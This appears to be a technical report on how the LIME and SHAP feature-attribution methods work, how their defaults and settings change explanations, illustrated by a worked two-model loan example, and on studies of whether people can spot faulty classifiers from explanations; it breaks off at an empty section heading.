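# Checking whether LIME and SHAP explanations of machine learning decisions are plausible

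## What LIME and SHAP compute, and what plausible and faithful mean

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine learning model. Each takes a trained model and a single case and returns one number per input feature, meant to show how much that feature contributed to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Free software packages implement both, and users mostly see the results as a bar chart.

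A lender might refuse a loan because a model puts the applicant's probability of default at 0.7. The credit analyst has a chart explaining the prediction, with a long bar beside "missed payments", a shorter one beside "income" and a small bar pointing the other way beside "years in current job". She has to decide whether to believe the chart, perhaps because she must give the applicant a reason. The chart could make sense to anyone in lending and still misdescribe the model, or it could look absurd because it accurately describes a model that is doing something absurd.

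The applicant is the instance, the single case being explained. The chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature for its part in one prediction. LIME and SHAP produce attributions post hoc, meaning after the model has been trained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that its scores are meaningful only relative to them. We therefore need to know how the scores are computed before asking whether a chart is convincing.

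The analyst may well run the same method on several model families (types of model that share a form). A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, so anyone can read the weights directly. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees also combine many trees, but training adds them in sequence, each one correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions. People use LIME and SHAP because they can't read the reasons for a prediction directly from the last three models, as they can with logistic regression.

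### LIME

A curve that bends a lot looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. LIME applies this to the model's output around one instance:

1. It generates artificial cases by randomly altering the instance (5,000 of them by default for tables, according to the documentation of the LIME package).
2. It runs the model on every artificial case and records the predictions.
3. It weights each artificial case by its proximity to the instance.
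4. It fits a simple linear model, the surrogate, to the weighted predictions.
5. It reports the surrogate's coefficients as the feature scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the instance, $z$ an artificial case, $f$ the model's output, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width that controls how fast the weights fall off. $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the explanation at $K$ features. They could not solve that version directly, so they first chose $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fitted the coefficients by least squares.

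The surrogate's input is $z'$, a simplified version of $z$ made up of zeros and ones. For text, each entry shows whether a word of the original document is still present. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME scores "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu.

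For a table of loan applicants, the LIME package simplifies each numerical column by default by cutting it into quartiles. The entry for income is 1 if the artificial applicant's income falls in the same quartile as the real applicant's, and 0 otherwise, so the bar in the chart is for, say, "income in the lowest quarter" rather than for income as such. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the values that the coefficients approach as the number of artificial cases grows. If the kernel is wide, so that all cases weigh about the same, their formula reduces to the model's average prediction when income lies in the applicant's quartile minus its average prediction when income lies in the other three.

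LIME's default kernel is also wide, so its explanations are not very local. The kernel's width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With that width, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a weight of 1 to an artificial applicant who falls in the same quartile as the real one in every column, and about 0.41 to one who does so in none, regardless of the number of columns.

Binning also means that any two applicants whose values fall in the same quartiles get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even when the model gives them different predictions. One surrogate cannot match both predictions, so LIME scores need not add up to the model's output for the instance. The package returns the surrogate's prediction and its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and an analyst can check both before reading the bars. Garreau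 and von Luxburg proved that default LIME gives a score of zero, apart from noise, to any feature the model never uses, and that for a linear model the scores are proportional to the model's coefficients.

### SHAP

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earn together when some contribute more than others. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for the instance being explained and its average output.

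The calculation needs a value $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, meaning every subset of the features. This is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the absent features take theirs from background data, a set of reference records that is often a sample of the training set. To find $v$ for the coalition of income and missed payments, the software copies the applicant's income and missed payments into each background record, runs the model on each of the resulting hybrids and averages the outputs. With $n$ background records $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(n)}$ and $\bar S$ for the absent features,

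$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

and the SHAP score of feature $j$, out of the full set $N$, is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference in brackets is how much the average prediction changes when feature $j$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ containing one other feature, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both others. Averaging over the orderings matters when features interact. If a model refuses applicants only when debt is high and income is low, whichever of the two joins later tends to be credited with most of the change, and averaging divides that credit between them.

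The scores obey a sum rule that LIME's lack:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction over the background data. If that average is 0.2 and the model's prediction for the applicant is 0.7, the bars must total 0.5. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. The second is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

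The theorem gives a unique way to divide the gap once someone has chosen $v$, but it doesn't determine which $v$ to choose. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known features, then simplified this to an average over background records by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are mutually independent, and they regard $v$ as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) reports, using a heart attack dataset, that correlated features cause problems for LIME as well.

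Exact calculation also gets out of hand quickly. Twenty features make over a million coalitions, and with 100 background records that comes to more than a hundred million model runs for one applicant. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, samples coalitions and recovers the scores by weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. What changes is the weighting. For a coalition that keeps $s$ of $M$ features, the weight is

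$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, KernelSHAP gives coalitions of one or three features a weight of 1/4 each and pairs a weight of 1/8. A case that keeps one of the applicant's values therefore gets the same weight as a case that keeps all but one, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily as a case moves away from the instance. KernelSHAP's formula gives the empty and the full coalition infinite weight, which forces the regression to match both the average prediction and the actual one and so guarantees the sum rule. LIME's designers picked its weights by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee showed that these weights do not produce Shapley values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places both methods in a group of eight that all fit a simple function to the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss function. It proves that no method does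 best over every neighbourhood, so neither LIME nor KernelSHAP is better in general.

KernelSHAP works on any model but introduces sampling error. TreeSHAP works only on trees and sums of trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes the TreeSHAP algorithm, which moves down each tree and tracks the proportion of coalitions that would end in each leaf. This reduces the running time from exponential to roughly $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. The result is exact for a given $v$. The SHAP package can define $v$ using either a separate background set, for which its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random records, or the counts of training records that went down each branch, which the model already stores.

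According to the same documentation, TreeSHAP explains the probability for a scikit-learn random forest, but for a boosted-tree classifier from the XGBoost library it explains the log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, by default. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98, so no fixed factor converts contributions in log-odds to contributions in probability. The LIME package works with class probabilities. An analyst who runs both packages on the same XGBoost classifier with default settings therefore gets two charts that explain different outputs.

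### A slope and a share of a gap

Even on the same output, the two methods measure different things. In a linear model where income has weight $w$, LIME with binning switched off recovers the slope, which is how fast the output changes as income changes. The SHAP score is $w$ times the difference between the applicant's income and the average income, which is how far this income moves the output from its average.

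For an applicant with exactly average income, SHAP's score for income is zero however large $w$ is, while LIME's score is still the slope. If an applicant has a below-average income and the model predicts less risk for higher incomes, LIME's score for income is negative because a higher income would lower the predicted risk. SHAP's score is positive because this applicant's income has raised the predicted risk above the average. Both scores are correct, but an analyst who thinks they measure the same quantity will conclude that one of them must be wrong.

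Raw LIME and SHAP numbers are therefore not comparable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) converts each LIME coefficient into the change in the surrogate's prediction when the feature moves from its training mean to the instance's value. Like a Shapley value, the result is a deviation from a baseline. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) has SHAP values in probability units and LIME coefficients per standard deviation of the training data. It compares either ranks or magnitudes, and divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores before comparing magnitudes. This removes the difference in units, but I don't expect it to make the two methods agree on the average-income applicant, whose income still ranks last under SHAP and may rank first under LIME.

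"Slope" also needs a qualification. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that LIME loses its obvious link with the model's gradient when it uses the default quartile bins. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for a linear model, the binned score is $w$ times the distance between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means. This score compares groups of applicants and is closer to SHAP's formula than to a slope, so anyone comparing the two methods first needs to know whether binning was on.

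### Plausibility and faithfulness

Once the analyst knows what the bars measure, she can ask whether to believe them, and that question has two parts. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language-processing models, but their definitions carry over to loans without change. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model actually reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other:

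- Plausible and faithful: the chart puts missed payments first, and missed payments did drive the model's score.
- Plausible and unfaithful: the chart puts missed payments first, but the model relied on the applicant's postcode.
- Implausible and faithful: LIME highlights the snow behind a husky that an image classifier took for a wolf, and the classifier did go by the snow.
- Implausible and unfaithful: the chart puts the application number first, although the model never uses the application number.

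The husky example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its explanations can become plausible because they sound very much like a person's, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful.

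Their argument for keeping the two properties apart is partly about consequences. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If it is convincing and wrong, that may be the worst case of all, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. The other part is about what people are able to judge. Someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and someone who does not understand it has nothing to check the explanation against except her own idea of how the decision ought to go. Her verdict measures plausibility, whatever the questionnaire calls it. (This is a little too strong for logistic regression, where she can read the weights.)

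Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. They list the original SHAP paper among the works that blur the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, and Lundberg and Lee did present agreement with human intuition as an advantage of SHAP.

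Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed that a faithful explanation can fail a plausibility test. They took a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which the exact contribution of each pixel is known, and altered its weights so that the top left corner always had the largest contribution. Accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent, but the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell on the digit dropped from 100 per cent to zero. The corner pixel raised every digit's score equally and so did not affect which digit was chosen, so the explanation is arguably more faithful to the raw scores than to the choice between digits. Still, a test that checks only where the highlight falls could not distinguish a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of an odd model. Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch with human knowledge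 should count against the model and not the explanation, but that follows only if the explanation is faithful, which the analyst does not know.

Faithfulness is easiest to measure on models that people can read, because the features they use are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per product review, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words. This is decent evidence that LIME finds the features a simple model uses, but weaker evidence about the size of the scores or about a forest of a thousand trees. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that, for complex models, a single local explanation permits no conclusions about the decision function unless one can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a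 matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so there will always be a case where it fails, and they ask instead whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of the data.

A faithful explanation can also mislead a reader who misunderstands what it shows. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers in which one stage picks out words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The picked words are faithful by construction, because the second stage receives nothing else. But the first stage could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the words it picks. When the researchers trained a separate network on those positions without the words, it predicted one such model's decisions on film reviews 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They do not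 claim that the classifier used this signal, only that nothing prevents it from doing so. LIME and SHAP charts can be misread in a more ordinary way. For example, an analyst who sees a SHAP score of zero beside income might wrongly tell an applicant with average income that income makes no difference to the model, when the score can be zero because the applicant's income is average.

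## One loan applicant, two models and four explanations

An analyst who applies two explanation methods to two models gets four charts for every applicant. She can learn about the models from differences between the charts only if she has ruled out other causes, such as different settings, units or random draws. The steps below are in the order she would take them.

1. Freeze the models. Retraining one of them midway would change the thing she is trying to explain.
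2. Choose instances to which the models give nearly the same prediction. Models that predict different things ought to have different explanations, so a difference there is no news.
3. Use the same feature columns, output scale and background data throughout. Otherwise the set-up alone can make two charts differ.
4. Record LIME's settings. They can change which feature comes first.
5. Write down which features ought to matter, and in what order, before looking at any chart. Almost any list of sensible features looks like the expected one after the fact.
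6. Run each method several times with different random seeds. A gap between two charts means little if it is smaller than the noise floor, which is how far one method's chart moves on a rerun with nothing else changed.
7. Compare the order and the signs of the scores, not their raw size. LIME and SHAP scores come in different units.
8. Compare the two methods on one model before comparing the models. Otherwise a difference between methods can pass for a difference between models.
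9. Change the inputs and run the model again. Its response is evidence that depends on neither method.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* is a good example of the set-up, although it uses only one random forest and so doesn't need to match predictions across models. Its author, Parv Patel, trained the forest on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel recorded a digital fingerprint of every split and leaf value, and checked that it had not changed after the last explanation. Patel also saved the settings, seeds and measures to a file before examining the final results.

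The forest needs a separate yes/no column for each occupation, each marital status and so on, 106 columns in all. Patel kept that conversion inside the model and gave LIME and SHAP only 12 columns. If they had received all 106, occupation alone would have had 15 scores, and LIME would have generated people with two occupations or none. The background data were 40 real people rather than averages, because the average of two occupation codes does not represent an occupation.

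Practitioners, too, say they compare order and sign. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them said the raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Comparing signs also takes some care when LIME runs without binning, as the applicant with a below-average income showed.

### What the packages do by default

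"Default settings" is a poor description of a LIME run. According to LIME's documentation, when binning is off, the package draws the artificial cases from a bell curve centred on the mean of the data, unless the user sets `sample_around_instance` to centre them on the applicant. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which compares LIME and SHAP on several measures of quality, instead describes LIME as sampling around the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ columns, but the package uses $0.75\sqrt{d}$. For two columns, these formulas give 1.22 and 1.06 respectively.

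Other software built on LIME has its own defaults. KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* turns binning off by default. According to the manual for lime, the R version, the kernel width has an effect only if the user replaces the default distance measure. So the analyst should record the values actually used.

For SHAP, the main thing to check is the output scale. TreeSHAP's scores for an XGBoost classifier are in log-odds unless the user chooses the "probability" option, which works only with background data, according to SHAP's documentation. KernelSHAP explains whatever function it is given, so its scores are in probability units if that function returns probabilities and the `link` setting stays at its default, "identity". The user can quickly check the scale with the sum rule. If the scores plus the average output come to 2.2 when the model gave a probability of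 0.9, the chart is in log-odds.

Two further defaults affect the comparison. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP has selected ten features by default since version 0.47, so in a model with twenty features at least ten get a score of exactly zero. Patel turned feature selection off because these zeros create ties in a ranking. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* points out that KernelSHAP's default budget covers every coalition for up to 11 features. With more features, it has to sample. Rerunning KernelSHAP on a table with few features should therefore give identical scores, while LIME's scores will always vary a little.

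### The applicant

Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant. The debt ratio $d$ is 0.2 for 80 per cent of applicants and 0.7 for the other 20 per cent, which gives a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The missed-payment flag $m$ is 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the rest, whatever their debt, so it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lender has two models of the probability of default:

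$$f_{\text{linear}}=0.05+0.5d+0.5m$$

$$f_{\text{step}}=0.1+0.6\,[d>0.4]+0.2m$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the debt ratio is above 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The second model is close to the smallest possible tree ensemble, with one tree that splits on debt and one that splits on missed payments.

The applicant has a debt ratio of 0.7 and a missed payment. The linear model gives $0.05+0.35+0.5=0.9$ and the step model gives $0.1+0.6+0.2=0.9$, so both refuse the loan with the same confidence.

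For SHAP, take all applicants as the background data. The step model's average prediction is $0.1+0.6\times0.2+0.2\times0.5=0.32$. Fixing only the debt ratio at the applicant's value raises the average to 0.80, fixing only the missed payment raises it to 0.42, and fixing both gives 0.90. There are two orders in which the features can join, and SHAP averages over them:

$$\phi_d=\tfrac12(0.80-0.32)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.42)=0.48$$

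$$\phi_m=\tfrac12(0.42-0.32)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.80)=0.10$$

The scores sum to 0.58, as they should, since $0.90-0.32=0.58$. For the linear model, multiplying each weight by the applicant's distance from the mean gives $0.5\times(0.7-0.3)=0.20$ for debt and $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$ for the missed payment. These sum to 0.45, which is the applicant's prediction, 0.90, minus the linear model's average prediction, also 0.45.

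With binning off and a kernel so narrow that no artificial applicant with a debt ratio below 0.4 has noticeable weight, LIME measures only the slope around the applicant, which the package reports per standard deviation. On the linear model, debt scores $0.5\times0.2=0.10$ and the missed payment scores $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. On the step model, the output does not change with small changes in debt ratio around 0.7, so debt scores 0, and the missed payment scores $0.2\times0.5=0.10$.

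| Model | Method | Debt ratio | Missed payment | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.20 | 0.25 | Missed payment |
| Linear | LIME, narrow kernel | 0.10 | 0.25 | Missed payment |
| Step | SHAP | 0.48 | 0.10 | Debt ratio |
| Step | LIME, narrow kernel | 0.00 | 0.10 | Missed payment |

Three of the four explanations put the missed payment first. To see what the models themselves do, it is enough to list their predictions for the four kinds of applicant that exist:

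| Debt ratio | Missed payment | Share of applicants | Linear model | Step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 40% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 40% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | No | 10% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The bottom row is our applicant. In the step model, lowering the applicant's debt ratio to 0.2 reduces the prediction by 0.6, while removing the missed payment reduces it by only 0.2. Debt therefore matters three times as much, and the majority is wrong. In the linear model, the reductions are 0.25 and 0.5, so the missed payment does matter more.

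LIME's score of zero is still correct, because it measures the effect of a small change in debt. If this applicant pays off enough to bring the debt ratio down from 0.7 to 0.6, or even to 0.45, the step model still returns 0.9. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* makes the general point that LIME can give a low score to a feature that is decisive for the prediction if changing it slightly has little effect.

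Units explain some, but not all, of the differences in the first table. The applicant's debt ratio is two standard deviations above the mean, and the missed-payment flag is one above. Multiplying LIME's scores on the linear model by those distances gives 0.20 and 0.25, which match SHAP's scores exactly, so the two methods differ there only in units. The same conversion on the step model leaves debt at zero, while SHAP gives it 0.48, because the two methods measure different things.

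With SHAP, the choice of background data can reverse the order of the features. Suppose the analyst explains the linear model against a sample in which 70 per cent of people have missed a payment and debt is distributed as before. For the same model and applicant, the score for the missed payment falls to $0.5\times(1-0.7)=0.15$, and debt, still at 0.20, moves into first place.

### How far LIME looks

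The narrow kernel was a choice, and the package would not have made it. The step lies 0.3 below the applicant's debt ratio, which is 1.5 standard deviations, and the default width for two columns is about 1.06 standard deviations. The package also takes the square root of the kernel formula given earlier in the report, which makes the weights fall more slowly (the source code of the R version, lime (2022), has the same square root). An artificial applicant exactly at the step, and otherwise identical to the real one, gets a weight of

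$$\sqrt{\exp\left(-\frac{1.5^2}{1.06^2}\right)}\approx0.37$$

With a width of 0.3 the weight would be about 0.000004. The step therefore has almost no effect on the explanation with the narrow kernel, but a considerable effect with the default one.

Where LIME centres its artificial applicants matters just as much. Measure debt in standard deviations from the data mean, so that the applicant is at 2 and the step at 0.5. By default the artificial applicants follow a bell curve centred on 0, and 69 per cent of them fall below the step. After weighting with a kernel of width $\sigma$ they follow another bell curve, with mean $\mu=2/(1+\sigma^2)$ and standard deviation $s=\sigma/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. At the default width these are 0.94 and 0.73, and 27 per cent of the total weight still lies below the step. With enough artificial applicants, the slope of the fitted line is the height of the step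 times the density of the weighted curve at the step. Writing $\varphi$ for the standard normal density,

$$0.6\times\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.5-\mu}{s}\right)\approx0.27$$

Debt now scores 0.27 and the missed payment still scores 0.10, so LIME now ranks debt first. If the analyst keeps the same width but centres the artificial applicants on the real one, only 2 per cent of the weight falls below the step, debt scores 0.04 and the missed payment ranks first again.

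| LIME settings, step model | Debt ratio | Missed payment | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bins, very narrow kernel | 0.00 | 0.10 | Missed payment |
| No bins, default width, centred on the applicant | 0.04 | 0.10 | Missed payment |
| No bins, default width, centred on the data mean | 0.27 | 0.10 | Debt ratio |
| Quartile bins (the package default) | 0.60 | 0.20 | Debt ratio |

When the artificial applicants are centred on the data mean, the order changes at a kernel width of about 0.63 standard deviations. The score for debt approaches 0.21 as the kernel widens. The linear model's scores stay the same at every width because its slope is the same everywhere.

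The last row, binned LIME, needs a different calculation. Since 80 per cent of applicants have a debt ratio of 0.2, all three quartile boundaries fall on 0.2 and only two bins remain, "0.2 or less" and "above 0.2". The score is again the difference between the applicant's bin and the rest, and the kernel width cancels out of Garreau and von Luxburg's formula when the features do not interact. Binned LIME therefore gives 0.60 and 0.20, the same amounts as changing the inputs gave. This match is partly luck, because the bins separate the only two debt ratios among the applicants. In a real dataset, a bin boundary would fall near the model's threshold only by chance.

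When features do interact, the kernel width can also matter when LIME uses bins. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on a dataset of wines and varied the width. One feature's score changed sign, so the feature appeared to raise the prediction at one width and lower it at another. *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of a simplified version of LIME, found that some widths can set a feature's score to zero even though the feature affects the prediction.

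A narrower kernel makes LIME's explanation more local, but it leaves few artificial cases with any weight, which makes the scores noisier. The small penalty in LIME's regression also starts to pull the scores towards zero, and in the binned version every score goes to zero as the width does. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for these reasons and consider the default satisfactory. I don't read that as advice about which question to ask. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a small change in debt needs a kernel narrower than the distance to the step, and she doesn't know in advance where the step is. She can try several widths, and if the order of the scores changes between them, she has learned that the model is nonlinear somewhere nearby.

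### Why the majority is no guide

When the charts conflict, choosing the feature that most explanations rank first does not resolve the conflict. A vote is useful when the answers are to the same question and their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel. The four explanations in the first table have no errors to cancel, since each is accurate for its own model and question. Counting them mixes results from two models and two questions.

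Three of the four explanations put the missed payment first, but two of those three explain the linear model. If the lender used the step model to refuse the loan, those two describe a formula that played no part in the decision. For the step model, SHAP puts debt first and LIME puts the missed payment first. If the analyst had left LIME's binning on, LIME would also have put debt first, and the four explanations would have been evenly split.

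The count also depends on which methods are included. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without binning gives scores close to those of gradient-based methods, which measure the model's slope directly. Adding three such methods would raise the number of results without testing anything new. LIME's ranking for the linear model is also less reliable than it looks. Both slopes are 0.5 in raw units, and the missed payment comes first only because the package divides each column by its standard deviation.

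Agreement between SHAP and LIME still has some value. On the linear model they agree, and changing the inputs confirms their explanations. But the analyst can check the explanations without comparing the two methods. Both methods have to run the model many times, so anyone who can use them can also run the model once on an altered copy of the applicant. The analyst must choose the alteration sensibly. Lowering the debt ratio to 0.2 compares the applicant with most other people, while lowering it to 0.45 would have shown no effect. Formal perturbation tests make that choice more systematically.

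### What the loan officer can tell

Suppose a loan officer follows the procedure and, before seeing any chart, writes down "missed payments first, then debt", which is a sensible expectation. Three of the four charts match it, but SHAP's chart of the step model does not. If the step model made the decision, she will reject the only chart that shows how much the high debt ratio contributed. A colleague who wrote "debt first" would accept that chart and reject the other three, including both accurate charts of the linear model.

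Neither of them can work out from the charts which model the lender used. Both models use debt and missed payments, the two features any loan officer would name, both count them as bad signs, and both give this applicant 0.9. The models differ in whether risk rises steadily with debt or jumps at 0.4, and in how much weight they give a missed payment. The officer knows something about how borrowers behave from her lending experience, but that doesn't show her which of these formulas somebody fitted. Her written expectation is still useful because it would have exposed a chart that put the application number first, but it can't show which of two sensible orders matches the lender's model.

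A single prediction for another applicant, with low debt and a missed payment, shows which model is in use, because the linear model gives 0.65 and the step model gives 0.30. The difference also matters to the original applicant. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.5, a clean payment record would get this applicant the loan under the linear model (0.40) but not under the step model (0.70), while reducing the debt ratio to 0.2 would work under the step model (0.30) but not under the linear model (0.65).

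## Whether people can spot a faulty model from its explanation

The loan officer could not tell from the charts which of two sensible models the lender had used. A plainly faulty model ought to be easier to spot, because an accurate explanation of it should contain something that makes no sense in lending. The paper that introduced LIME provides the best-known evidence that people can catch a bad model this way.

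### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. It is a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception, a Google image network. On 60 photographs outside its training set, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

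The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which show the patches of the image that count towards the prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each answer mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent, and the majority judgement was used.

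| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect on finding the flaw is large. The number of students who had not named the snow fell from 15 to two after they saw the explanations. The effect on trust is smaller, because 17 students already distrusted a classifier that had just made two mistakes in ten. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. It also had no sound classifier, so it can't show how often students would have distrusted a good model after seeing its explanations.

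*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) addresses part of the first problem. Its experiments test whether people can predict a classifier's decisions after a training phase, and one uses a similar set of husky and wolf photographs. They also control for the possibility that explanations help simply by making people pay more attention. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier than no explanations did, so extra attention is unlikely to be the only reason explanations help.

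### Choosing between two text classifiers

A second test by Ribeiro and colleagues is stronger evidence because it compares a better model with a worse one. Both are support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, that sort documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The worse model was trained on posts in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. The better one was trained on the same posts with many of the features that would be useless elsewhere removed. To test both models on other material, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject.

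| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the usual accuracy test would pick the first classifier, which does little better than chance on the new pages. LIME's explanations show why by highlighting words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those posts are in the atheism class.

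The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, one for each combination of two explanation methods and two ways of picking documents, with 100 people in each. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and an algorithm that picks documents whose explanations cover as many important words as possible without repeating each other.

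Other Turk workers then repaired the worse classifier. They saw ten explanations at a time and marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of work in total, accuracy on the web pages had improved considerably. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. With the better way of picking documents, they removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of those words.

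### Why these flaws were easy to find

Both flaws were visible in the kind of explanation people were shown. LIME explains a photograph by scoring patches of it, and snow fills whole patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention that LIME could not explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro" in this way, because the tint is everywhere and no set of patches can represent it. For the same reason, a chart with one bar per column can't show a loan analyst that someone mislabelled a third of the defaults in the training data.

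People also knew the right answer without the model's help. The students could tell a husky from a wolf, and the Turk workers knew that "Posting" is not a religious word. The paper makes this assumption explicit in a simulation that replaces the user with a program. The program chooses between pairs of random forests, some of which rely on artificial features, and treats every artificial feature in an explanation as untrustworthy. LIME did well in this test, but a real user would have to work out which features were artificial.

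*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, such as wolves appearing with snow. The researchers planted such patterns in training data, examined the resulting explanations, and ran a study in which they warned only one group of practitioners about possible spurious patterns. They concluded that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible pattern if the practitioner knows about it in advance. For unknown patterns, none of the methods they tested was conclusive.

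*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting a spurious signal even when the signal is unknown. But it scores the explanation methods, and people may not notice when a method's output is different for a faulty model.

### Data scientists and planted problems

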